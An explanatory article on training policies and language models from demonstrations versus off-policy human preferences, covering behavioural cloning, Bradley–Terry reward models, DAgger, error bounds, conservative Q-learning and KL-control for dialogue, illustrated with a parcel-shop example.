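# Imitating demonstrations versus learning from off-policy human preferences

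## Demonstrations, preferences and off-policy data

Imitation learning and preference learning are two ways of training a machine to act when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. In imitation learning, the machine learns to copy records of someone doing a task. In preference learning, it receives people's reactions to behaviour, such as a vote for one of two answers, and learns to produce more of what they favoured. Chatbot developers often use both in turn on the same system. Many organisations already hold large archives of past behaviour, such as customer-service logs, driving records or chat transcripts. They have to decide whether to train a machine to imitate that behaviour, search the archives for signs of what worked, or pay for new trials.

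### Policies and demonstrations

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$. A driver's policy assigns probabilities to steering movements for each view of the road. A language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, fits the same definition, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, explain. The situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

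$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Because of this product, one can also treat an entire reply as a single action, which keeps examples small.

An imaginary shop has kept 100 replies that its staff sent to customers who wrote "my parcel is late", and has recorded whether each customer was satisfied.

| Reply | Times sent | Satisfied customers | Satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
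| Stock apology | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Request for the order number | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Offer to trace the parcel | 10 | 9 | 90% |

The staff's policy is therefore 60% apology, 30% request and 10% offer to trace, and it satisfies 36 in 100 customers. If the rates in the last column held for every customer, always offering to trace would satisfy 90 in 100.

A demonstration is a recorded example of behaviour to copy, with no score attached. In the shop's records the demonstrations are the replies themselves, which the second column counts. The simplest way to learn from them is behavioural cloning, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as treating the policy like a classifier: situations go in, and the demonstrated actions serve as the correct labels. Given $N$ demonstrations $(s_i, a_i)$, training looks for the policy that maximises the average log-probability of what the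 demonstrator did:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Because of the logarithm, the objective heavily penalises a policy that gives a very low probability to something people really did. A demonstrated action contributes −0.69 to the sum if the policy gave it a probability of 0.5, and −4.6 if the policy gave it 0.01. With plenty of data, the objective amounts to minimising the forward KL divergence, an asymmetric measure of how far the policy's probabilities are from the demonstrator's. Practitioners call the same procedure supervised fine-tuning when they apply it to a pretrained language model. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers mask out the user's prompt so that the model learns to predict only the response.

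For the shop, the quantity to maximise is

$$0.6 \log \pi(\text{apology}) + 0.3 \log \pi(\text{request}) + 0.1 \log \pi(\text{trace})$$

and the satisfaction rates appear nowhere in it. Imagine a second shop whose staff sent exactly the same 100 replies, but whose customers liked the apology 90% of the time and the offer to trace only 20% of the time. The two sets of demonstrations are identical, so cloning must treat the two shops identically, although the best reply in one is the worst in the other.

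Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to infer from the demonstrated replies how good they were. It looks for a reward, a number expressing how desirable each action is, that would explain why the demonstrator acted as they did. However, Murphy points out that infinitely many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. The lecture notes *Imitation Learning* give the extreme case of a reward of zero for every action, which makes all policies equally good.

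Researchers narrow the possibilities by making an assumption about the demonstrator. A common one, which Murphy sets out, is that the probability of a course of action is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so good actions are common and bad ones rare. In the shop example, this assumption gives the stock apology a reward $\ln(60/10) \approx 1.8$ higher than the offer to trace, even though the offer is the better reply. The assumption suits experts, who habitually do what works, but it misleads when the demonstrators are busy people using a template. Demonstrations therefore carry information about value only to the extent that the demonstrator was already choosing well, and we can't tell from the demonstrations alone whether that was so.

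### Rewards and comparisons

Reinforcement learning methods search for the policy with the highest expected total reward. If the shop scored each satisfied customer as 1 and each dissatisfied one as 0, its staff's policy would average 0.36 per reply. Real tasks seldom have such a simple reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is unclear how to define a suitable reward in terms of the robot's sensors, and a plausible attempt may reward something other than a scrambled egg.

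Christiano and colleagues asked people to watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games and mark which was better. Each judgement typically took three to five seconds. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for the system to learn most of the tasks tested, even though the judges saw less than 1% of what it did. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found them easier to give in some domains. Another advantage, this time over demonstrations, is that the judge only needs to recognise good behaviour. Few people could demonstrate a backflip by operating the joints of a simulated robot, but most could tell which of two attempts looks more like one.

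A vote like this is an explicit human preference. Preferences can also be implicit, as when a customer replies warmly, replies curtly or doesn't reply. The shop's satisfaction column could have come from either kind.

To turn comparisons into rewards, researchers need a model of how people choose. Bradley and Terry (1952), in *Rank analysis of incomplete block designs*, set out the method that now bears their names. It is popular partly for its economy: *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) includes a demonstration that, under plausible constraints, it is the simplest model for paired comparisons on an explicit measure of simplicity. Each item has a hidden strength $p$, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward $r$ gives

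$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Chess players will recognise the idea, since a gap in Elo points predicts the chance of winning a game in the same way.

If the strength of each parcel reply is its odds of satisfying a customer, the strengths are 9 for the offer to trace (nine satisfied customers for each one who is not), 1 for the request and 0.25 for the apology. The rewards are the natural logarithms of those odds, or 2.20, 0 and −1.39. The reward for the offer is 3.58 higher than the reward for the apology, and $\sigma(3.58) = 0.973$, so the model predicts that the offer wins about 97% of votes between the two. The same figure results if a judge finds each reply acceptable,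 independently, at the rate in the table, and votes only when exactly one of the two is acceptable. Only the offer is acceptable in $0.9 \times 0.8 = 72\%$ of cases and only the apology in $0.1 \times 0.2 = 2\%$, so the offer wins 72 of every 74 votes, or about 97%.

The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction. For example, dividing all three strengths by ten leaves every predicted vote the same but lowers the satisfaction rates from 90%, 50% and 20% to about 47%, 9% and 2%. Comparisons can therefore show which reply is better and by how much, but not whether the better reply is good.

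The model also places all responses on a single scale. If the offer beats the request by odds of 9 to 1, and the request beats the apology by 4 to 1, then the offer must beat the apology by 36 to 1, even if no one has compared them. This reduces the number of comparisons needed where the assumption holds, but no set of rewards can fit judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. People also make mistakes even when the gap is wide, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 97% above to 93%.

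With three replies one could fit three strengths directly. With millions of possible replies, developers train a reward model, a neural network that scores any reply to any prompt. The usual recipe, in Lambert's account, takes a language model, adds a small output layer that produces a single number, and adjusts the whole to maximise the average of

$$\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

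over the recorded comparisons. The result can score replies that no person has judged, which is the reason for building it and also the reason to distrust it. Developers then train the policy to earn higher scores, commonly with a penalty for drifting from the reference model it started as (KL-control), or they skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons themselves (direct preference optimisation).

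### Whose behaviour, and whether more can be gathered

Two distinctions recur throughout the literature, and writers often blur them. The first is whose behaviour is in the data. Data are on-policy if the current version of the policy being trained produced them, and off-policy if they came from anything else, such as a person, another system or an earlier version of the policy. The second is whether new data can be added during training. Offline learning uses a fixed dataset, so the policy can't try new behaviour as it trains, whereas online learning keeps collecting data.

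Learning can be both off-policy and online. In a classic arrangement that Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a policy acts, adds its experience to a growing buffer that also holds its predecessors' data, and trains on the whole buffer. Most of the data are off-policy, but the learning is online because the policy keeps collecting data. Some authors call offline learning "batch" learning, which can be confusing because, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) warns, "batch" can also describe a method that gathers a new batch at every round.

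Language models add a twist of their own, because a judged reply has two parts that differ greatly in cost. Computers can write new replies by the million, while judgements take people's time. In a common form of preference training the current model writes fresh replies and a reward model, fitted earlier to stored comparisons, scores them. The replies are on-policy, but no new human evidence enters, and Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, accordingly class such methods as a form of offline learning. For the shop, the four combinations look like this:

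| | No new human evidence (offline) | New human evidence (online) |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy replies | Train on the 100 stored replies, with or without the customers' reactions | Keep serving customers and train on the growing archive of what earlier versions sent |
| On-policy replies | The current model writes new replies, and a reward model fitted to old judgements scores them | The current model writes new replies, and customers judge them |

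Strictly, on-policy data come from the current version of the policy being trained. Lambert observes that people who work on preference tuning also use the term for replies from the same edition of the model, such as a copy saved just before preference training began. A reported advantage for "on-policy data" may therefore refer to replies sampled continually during training, or only to stored replies from a closely related model.

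Zhao and colleagues class both demonstrations and stored preferences as off-policy data, since in both cases the learner learns from behaviour that it did not itself just produce. Only the preference data includes a human reaction to that behaviour.

Both methods learn from a fixed dataset, so neither allows exploration, which means trying actions of uncertain value to learn whether they are better. The dataset doesn't show what would have followed from an action nobody took, and, as Murphy adds, the learner cannot test its guess by trying the action. Success therefore depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the policy that produced the data gives to the behaviour one wants to learn.

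The shop's staff offered to trace the parcel in only ten of the 100 replies. Nine satisfied customers out of ten would be consistent with a true satisfaction rate anywhere from roughly 60% to 98%. The staff never offered to refund the postage, so no analysis of these replies could measure how well customers would receive that offer. Levine and colleagues assume that the data cover the rewarding behaviour well enough, but concede that they know of no useful condition on a dataset that would guarantee success.

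### The three views

There are three views on what the shop should do. The first is that it should clone good examples, either by having skilled staff write replies or by picking out the best of the old ones. This needs no theory of reward, but it relies entirely on the choice of demonstrator. The second is that the shop should keep all 100 replies, along with customers' reactions to them, and shift the policy towards what satisfied people. The mediocre replies then become useful evidence too, and the shop doesn't have to experiment on customers. Avoiding experiments matters in dialogue because, as Levine and colleagues note, trials with live people may cost too much at the scale that training needs. The third view is that the system must try new behaviour while it learns, and that people must judge what it tries. Its supporters can cite Christiano and colleagues, who found that gathering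 feedback during training improved performance and kept the system from exploiting flaws in its learned reward. For the shop, this would mean sending some customers untested replies.

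## The case for imitating demonstrations

Cloning doesn't require a definition of success, which can be hard to write down for tasks like driving or scrambling an egg. *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) uses a driving reward with three terms: progress along the intended route, a safe gap to the vehicle ahead, and smoothness. None of them covers traffic lights, so a car can score well while running a red light on an empty road. A clone of careful drivers would tend to stop at the light because they did, without anyone having to specify that rule.

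For the same reason, a clone has no score to exploit. Reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that exploits scoring mistakes. A clone can copy its demonstrators' bad habits, but its training doesn't reward new ones.

Training is also comparatively stable, because cloning imitates recorded actions that stay the same throughout. Many reinforcement learning methods instead estimate the long-term value of each action and update each estimate using other estimates that may be wrong. On a fixed dataset, such a method can overrate actions that do not appear in the data.

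Nearly every modern language model and large-scale robot policy starts with imitation. For language models, this includes pretraining, where human writing serves as the demonstrations, and supervised fine-tuning. According to *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026), large-scale robot control relies mainly on behavioral cloning and related methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any study of offline reinforcement learning. If a more sophisticated method can't beat it, the dataset may not contain enough information for reliable improvement.

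### Compounding errors and DAgger

The best-known objection to cloning is that mistakes can compound in tasks with many steps. A clone learns only from situations that the demonstrators encountered. One mistake may take it outside those situations, where its next action is little better than a guess and can take it even further away.

Suppose a task has $H$ steps (its horizon) and the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, as measured on the demonstrator's own situations. In the worst case, the first mistake ruins everything after it. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and it costs the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this sum to explain the standard result:

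$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\le\; H^2\epsilon$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 100-step task loses 4.9 steps on average and a 200-step task loses 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). It starts by cloning the expert as usual. The clone then performs the task, and the expert labels every situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. A new clone is trained on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. In the shop, a supervisor would read the system's own conversations, including those it handled badly, and write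 what she would have said next.

Ross and colleagues tried this on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. The ordinary clone kept falling off however many laps the human expert drove, because the laps were all much alike and didn't show how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding about one lap of data, the kart never fell off. They saw a similar problem in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against an obstacle, a position absent from the demonstrations. The DAgger versions learned to get unstuck, and the best covered about 3,000 units of a stage roughly 4,250 units long. The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where each guess at a letter depends only slightly on the one before. DAgger raised the share of correctly read characters from 83.6% to 85.5%.

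How much DAgger can help depends on whether mistakes are reversible. Ross and colleagues proved that its extra loss is at most about $uH\epsilon$, where $H$ is the length of the task and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road, the expert steers back within a second or two, so $u$ is small and the total loss grows only in proportion to $H$. If a single mistake is fatal, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the guarantee is no better than the one for ordinary cloning.

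DAgger also needs an expert who is available to answer questions during training. An archive of old chats or driving records doesn't show what its authors would have done in situations they never faced. DAgger is therefore a good argument for imitation in general, but of little use to someone who has only the archive.

### Does the error have to grow with the task?

The figure of $H^2\epsilon$ takes the error rate as given, although longer demonstrations also contain more examples to learn from. Earlier researchers showed quadratic growth using an example that assumes the learner errs at a fixed rate. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a real clone would make no errors in that example after seeing a single demonstration.

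Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, therefore ask how quickly the error falls with the number of complete demonstrations, $n$. Their answer is that cloning with the logarithmic loss described earlier need not get worse as tasks get longer. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, the shortfall in total reward is at most of the order of

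$$\frac{R \,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward available in one run of the task, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses between, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The horizon does not appear in the formula.

A simplified version of the argument assumes that every candidate policy is deterministic and that the expert's own policy is among them. If a candidate departs from the expert at some point in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance that it matches all $n$ recorded runs is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. With $|\Pi|$ candidates, the chance that any candidate this bad survives is at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$. Setting that bound equal to $\delta$ gives $p = \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. A run that departs from the expert loses at most $R$, so the expected loss is at most $pR$. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations,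 there is a 99% probability that every surviving policy departs from the expert in at most about 1.8% of runs. The bound is the same for runs of ten steps or ten thousand, because $p$ is a fraction of whole runs.

The result requires that the total reward not grow with the length of the task, as when a robot is scored only on whether it completes a job. If each step earns up to one point, $R = H$ and the loss grows linearly, which is still much better than quadratically. The range of candidate policies must not grow with the length of the task either. Using one neural network at every step, rather than learning a separate rule for each, helps to satisfy this condition. The learner's model must also be able to represent the expert's behaviour. A weaker version of the guarantee covers experts who vary their actions, which matters for language because people answer the same question in many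 ways.

In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that error did not rise markedly with the length of the task for a given number of demonstrations. They also proved that, in general, asking the expert questions during training can't improve on cloning. This holds, up to a logarithmic factor, even if one counts only the questions and not the runs of the task. Questions can save effort when the task satisfies fairly strong additional assumptions.

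Rajaraman and colleagues had reached a related conclusion by a different route. They considered tasks with $|\mathcal{S}|$ distinct situations, up to one point of reward per step, and an expert who may follow a different rule at every step. From $N$ demonstrations, cloning loses at most about $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$, with an extra factor of $\log N$ if the expert's actions vary. They also proved that any learner that sees no rewards loses at least about $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$ on some task. Apart from the logarithm, then, no method of using the demonstrations does better than cloning in the worst case, even one such as DAgger that can query the expert. The proof relies on situations that never came up during data collection, where the learner has no information about what the expert would do or what its own actions would lead to, so it can only guess.

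The quadratic growth here is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result. If the expert may use a different rule at each step, the learner must get $|\mathcal{S}|H$ separate choices right, and the logarithm of the number of candidate policies grows in proportion to $H$. The available reward also grows in proportion to $H$, so the product of the two grows as $H^2$. The worst case is also consistent with DAgger's success on the race track, where the expert could nearly always steer back.

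The learner does benefit from knowing exactly how its actions change the situation, for example through an accurate simulator. For this case, Rajaraman and colleagues give a method whose loss grows as $H^{3/2}$, which makes the guarantee about ten times better on a 100-step task. The method copies the expert wherever the demonstrations show what to do. Elsewhere, it uses the simulator to choose actions that lead to each situation about as often as the expert reaches it.

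### When the demonstrators are not perfect

All these results measure the clone against its demonstrator, and even a perfect clone of a mediocre demonstrator is mediocre. With unlimited records, a clone of the shop's staff would still satisfy no more customers than the staff do.

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) expresses this objection as two formulas. It compares cloning with a conservative form of offline reinforcement learning, which uses the same records plus the rewards. This method estimates the long-term value of each action, subtracts a penalty that is larger for actions with fewer records, and picks the action with the highest remaining value. If the staff had sent a reply only once, to a customer who happened to be satisfied, that reply would have a perfect success rate but a large penalty.

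The comparison turns on a number called the concentrability coefficient, $C^*$, which measures how well the data cover the best behaviour. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be how often the best policy meets situation $s$ and takes action $a$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be how often that pair occurs in the process that produced the data. Then $C^*$ is the smallest number for which

$$\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^* \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

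If the data come from the best policy, $C^* = 1$. In the shop, the best policy would always offer to trace the parcel, but the staff did so 10% of the time, so $C^* = 10$. If the best reply never appeared, $C^*$ would be infinite and neither method would have a guarantee.

Kumar and colleagues assume that the total reward in any run is at most 1. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, and with $N$ now standing for the number of recorded steps, their upper limits on the loss are

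$$\text{cloning:}\quad \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|\mathcal{S}|H}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{offline RL:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}$$

More data shrinks every term except the first one for cloning. That term remains because a clone converges to the policy that produced the data, including its mistakes. The proof shows that this policy departs from the best action with probability at most $(C^*-1)/2$ per step. Each departure can lose at most the whole reward of 1, so the total loss over $H$ steps is at most $(C^*-1)H/2$.

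Even a tiny imperfection can matter on a long task. If $C^* = 1.001$, the best policy takes each action in each situation at most 0.1% more often than the demonstrators did. On a task with $H = 100$, the first term is still 0.05, or 5% of the maximum reward. The formula gives an upper limit, so the true lasting loss could be smaller. It could be larger only because of the constants the formula leaves out.

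The same formulas also favour cloning when data are scarce. With $C^* = 1.001$, $H = 100$, and the constants and logarithms set to 1, the limits are as follows.

| Recorded steps per distinct situation | Cloning | Conservative offline RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.150 | 0.416 |
| 40,000 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

The crossover at 40,000 steps is only illustrative, since the true constants could change it substantially. But it fits the common intuition that cloning suits a small set of excellent demonstrations and other methods suit a huge, uneven archive.

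When $C^*$ is exactly 1, neither method does better in the worst case. Kumar and colleagues adapted a proof by Rajaraman and colleagues to show that any offline method must lose about $|\mathcal{S}|H/N$ on some task, and cloning matches that bound up to logarithmic factors. The error all comes from situations missing from the data, and knowing the rewards of other actions elsewhere doesn't help there.

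Exact equality is easily lost, however, because human experts make mistakes and a robot may start from positions that were rare during data collection. In such near-perfect cases, Kumar and colleagues argue, which method does better depends on how many steps are critical, meaning that only a few actions will work. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes to the door, and rewards help it learn that most of them are fine, so it has to be precise only in the doorway. Cloning trains it to reproduce the exact route everywhere. Along a cliff edge, every step is critical, so offline reinforcement learning loses this advantage.

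They also conclude that offline reinforcement learning can do better with flawed data than cloning does with the same amount of expert data, provided the flawed data covers the situations that the best policy visits often. Its loss can then grow with the square root of the task's length, while cloning's grows in proportion to the length. Failures are useful here because they show which actions to avoid and what happens next. Cloning only the most successful runs improves the average quality of the examples, but it throws data away, and its loss still grows in proportion to the task's length.

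Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used offline method that lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data. They ran it on simulated robot arms that open drawers and grasp objects, and on a four-legged robot navigating mazes. The table gives the scores as percentages. The last column is for imperfect data, including failed attempts, in the same quantity as the expert data.

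| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL without tuning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Medium maze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | |
| Medium maze, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 | |
| Large maze | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | |
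| Large maze, varied starts | 1.3 | 0.0 | 5.1 | |

The results with noisy data are striking, particularly on the longest of the three arm tasks, where the score rose from 14.5% to 85.7%. The results with expert data are more mixed. In four further tasks, a simulated hand learned from human demonstrations. Tuned CQL did better than cloning with a hammer (78.1% against 71.0%), worse at opening a door (79.1% against 86.3%) and about the same with a pen. Both methods scored zero on moving an object. Without tuning, CQL scored below cloning on nine of the 11 tasks overall. This supports the claim that cloning is easier to get right, although the tuning used only the recorded data.

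On seven Atari games, which can run for 27,000 steps, untuned CQL was comparable to cloning on expert data, and tuned CQL was better. CQL trained on noisy data was significantly better than cloning trained on expert data. Kumar and colleagues also tried a halfway method that estimates how good the recorded behaviour is, then shifts the policy towards the better actions once. It did significantly worse than CQL on the noisy Atari data, even though they chose its settings using live trials.

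These tests favoured a method that relies on rewards, because it is easy to check whether a drawer is open, and Atari games have built-in scores. A shop that hadn't recorded customer satisfaction would have had no rewards to give the algorithm.

### Comparisons since 2025

Guillen-Perez tested the same question on records of real traffic, using about 200,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The strongest clone and CQL used the same kind of neural network. In simulations of 1,000 new scenarios, CQL succeeded 3.2 times as often as that clone and had a collision rate 7.4 times lower. The clone predicted individual actions accurately but failed over longer drives, as the theory of compounding errors would suggest.

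The large margin calls for some caution because CQL was trained with a carefully designed reward that the clone lacked, so the comparison measures the value of that information as well as of the algorithm. The clone was also fairly simple, predicting a single steering and acceleration value by minimising squared error, which can produce an average of two sensible manoeuvres rather than either one. Clones that can represent several distinct ways of doing a task are stronger baselines. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) includes results for two such clones on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot and maze data. They performed comparably to many popular offline methods without using reinforcement learning. Some reported advantages over cloning may therefore be due to a weak clone.

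Some problems remain even with more expressive models and more data. Park and Levine used a simulator that generates robot demonstrations designed to resemble human ones. It can produce up to 200,000 steps a second, so they could train on new demonstrations indefinitely. On two tasks, policies that chose a new action at every step still failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time worked far better.

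One possible explanation is that choosing more often gives errors more chances to compound. Park and Levine note, however, that other researchers matched the performance of committed sequences with a policy that chose at every step but from an older observation. Another explanation is that human movements depend on what the person was already doing, which can't be determined from a snapshot of the current situation. If so, a policy given only the snapshot cannot represent the demonstrator, and the guarantee from Foster and colleagues doesn't apply.

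Park and Levine also found that enlarging a dataset could slightly lower performance, even though both the smaller and larger sets came from the same source. In one comparison, training on 10,000 demonstrations gave better results than training on 50,000, and the same happened with models four times larger. In other tests, the robot kept getting better at its task while its predictions on unseen demonstrations got worse, so prediction error is a poor guide to when a clone is ready.

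Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Offline Behavioral Data Selection*, found a similarly loose connection between prediction error and performance in simulated running and hopping robots. Cloning needed between 1% and 5% of the examples to reach 90% of its performance with the full dataset. Two standard image-recognition datasets needed about 20%. The connection was clear when the situations in the data came from experts, but much weaker when they came from less skilled policies. Lei and colleagues attribute the weaker connection to training on situations that an expert would seldom meet.

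Many of the "demonstrations" in that study came from offline reinforcement learning. For datasets of mixed or medium quality, Lei and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning to extract a near-expert policy, relabelled the recorded situations with that policy's actions, and then applied behavioural cloning to the relabelled data. Their results therefore show that the two methods can work in sequence, but not which is better.

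Robotics researchers have another reason to prefer cloning, at least at the start. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) argues that offline reinforcement learning is better suited to large, possibly flawed datasets than to typical robot datasets, where people can more easily select successful demonstrations. Its method starts with an existing clone, estimates the value of actions from that clone's behaviour, and uses the estimates to guide further learning on the robot.

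## The case for learning from recorded conversations

Recorded conversations contain implicit ratings that behavioural cloning ignores, such as a customer's "brilliant, thank you". Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots to elicit such reactions, using only conversations people had already had with other chatbots. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, repeated the work with about three times as much data. The method is called Way Off-Policy learning because the data came from over 40 chatbots with different designs and training texts.

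Learning offline let the researchers check each chatbot before strangers talked to it. As an example of the risk, they cite the chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler within 24 hours. A fixed archive also lets researchers decide what to reward after the conversations have been recorded. The researchers used the same conversations to train one chatbot to make people laugh and another to cheer them up.

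### Why ordinary Q-learning overvalues missing replies

Both studies started from Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. It trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ (here, the next token) in situation $s$ and choosing the best actions afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The target doesn't depend on who chose $a$, so in principle Q-learning can learn from any chatbot's conversations.

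Taking the maximum leads to overestimation, because every estimate contains some error and the maximum favours actions whose errors happen to be positive. If all actions are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of eight estimates is on average 1.4 standard deviations too high. Eight is about the number of actions in a simple video game. The chatbots had a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, which raises the average overestimate to 4.0 standard deviations. Each inflated estimate then enters the target for the previous token, so errors spread backwards through the conversation.

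The errors are worst for replies that are rare in the records or missing from them. A system that learns from live trials can correct these errors, because it tries the overrated reply and gets a poor reaction, but a system that learns only from a fixed record can't test its estimates. If a network predicted that a postage refund, which the parcel shop's staff never offered, would satisfy 95% of customers, a system using Q-learning would offer everyone a refund. It could choose a meaningless string of words for the same reason.

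### Four remedies

As a first remedy, Jaques and colleagues copied the weights of a language model trained to imitate human conversation into the Q-network. They also kept the original model as a prior, $p(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each token in ordinary conversation. The model had learned from film dialogue and Reddit posts, which are a much better guide to plausible language than a few thousand chats.

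An existing method, batch-constrained Q-learning, samples a few actions from a model of the data and takes the one with the highest estimate. The researchers adapted it to text as a competitor. Their own second remedy, KL-control, builds the prior into the objective instead. For a policy $q$ over whole replies $y$, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(y)]/c - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where a smaller $c$ gives more weight to the reward. One can find the best policy by writing out both terms and rearranging:

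$$\sum_y q(y)\left[\frac{r(y)}{c} + \log p(y) - \log q(y)\right] = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/c}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/c}$$

The number $Z$ does not depend on $q$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The maximum is therefore at $q = q^*$. To get $q^*$, we multiply the prior probability of each reply by $\exp(\text{reward}/c)$ and rescale so that the total is 1.

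For the parcel shop, let the prior be the staff's own policy, let the reward be the satisfaction rate, and set $c = 0.2$.

| Reply | Prior share | Reward | $e^{r/c}$ | Prior × $e^{r/c}$ | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock apology | 60% | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 11% |
| Request for the order number | 30% | 0.5 | 12.2 | 3.7 | 26% |
| Offer to trace the parcel | 10% | 0.9 | 90.0 | 9.0 | 63% |

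Satisfaction rises from 36% to about 72%. Always offering to trace would satisfy 90% of customers, but its distance from the prior lowers its overall score to 2.20, compared with 2.66 for the mixture and 1.80 for the staff's policy. The result depends heavily on $c$. With $c = 1$, satisfaction reaches only 42%, and with $c = 0.05$ the policy offers to trace 99.9% of the time.

The calculation above assumes that the rewards are right, but the prior is most useful when some of them are badly wrong. Suppose the network scored a garbled reply at 1.7, nearly twice the score of the best real one, and the prior gave that reply a chance of one in a million. Q-learning would choose it every time, while KL-control would choose it about 0.03% of the time. The protection is weaker for replies that sound natural but are missing from the record. If the prior gave a postage refund a 1% chance and the network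 estimated its reward at 0.95, the shop would offer refunds about 8% of the time without any evidence that customers liked them.

For each token, the penalty adds two terms to the reward, $\log p(a \mid s)$ and $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$. The first rewards plausible words, and the second rewards spreading probability over several words, which matters because dialogue models tend to repeat a few stock replies.

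The third remedy replaces the maximum with a soft update, which the researchers call $\Psi$-learning (psi-learning):

$$\Psi(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} e^{\Psi(s',a')}$$

The policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\Psi}$. For the three parcel replies, with no later turns to consider, $\Psi$ is 0.49, 1.30 and 2.20, so the soft value (the logarithm of the summed exponentials) is 2.66. This is between the average value of the staff's replies (1.8 in the same units) and the value of the best one (4.5). The garbled reply would raise the maximum from 4.5 to 8.5 but the soft value by less than 0.001.

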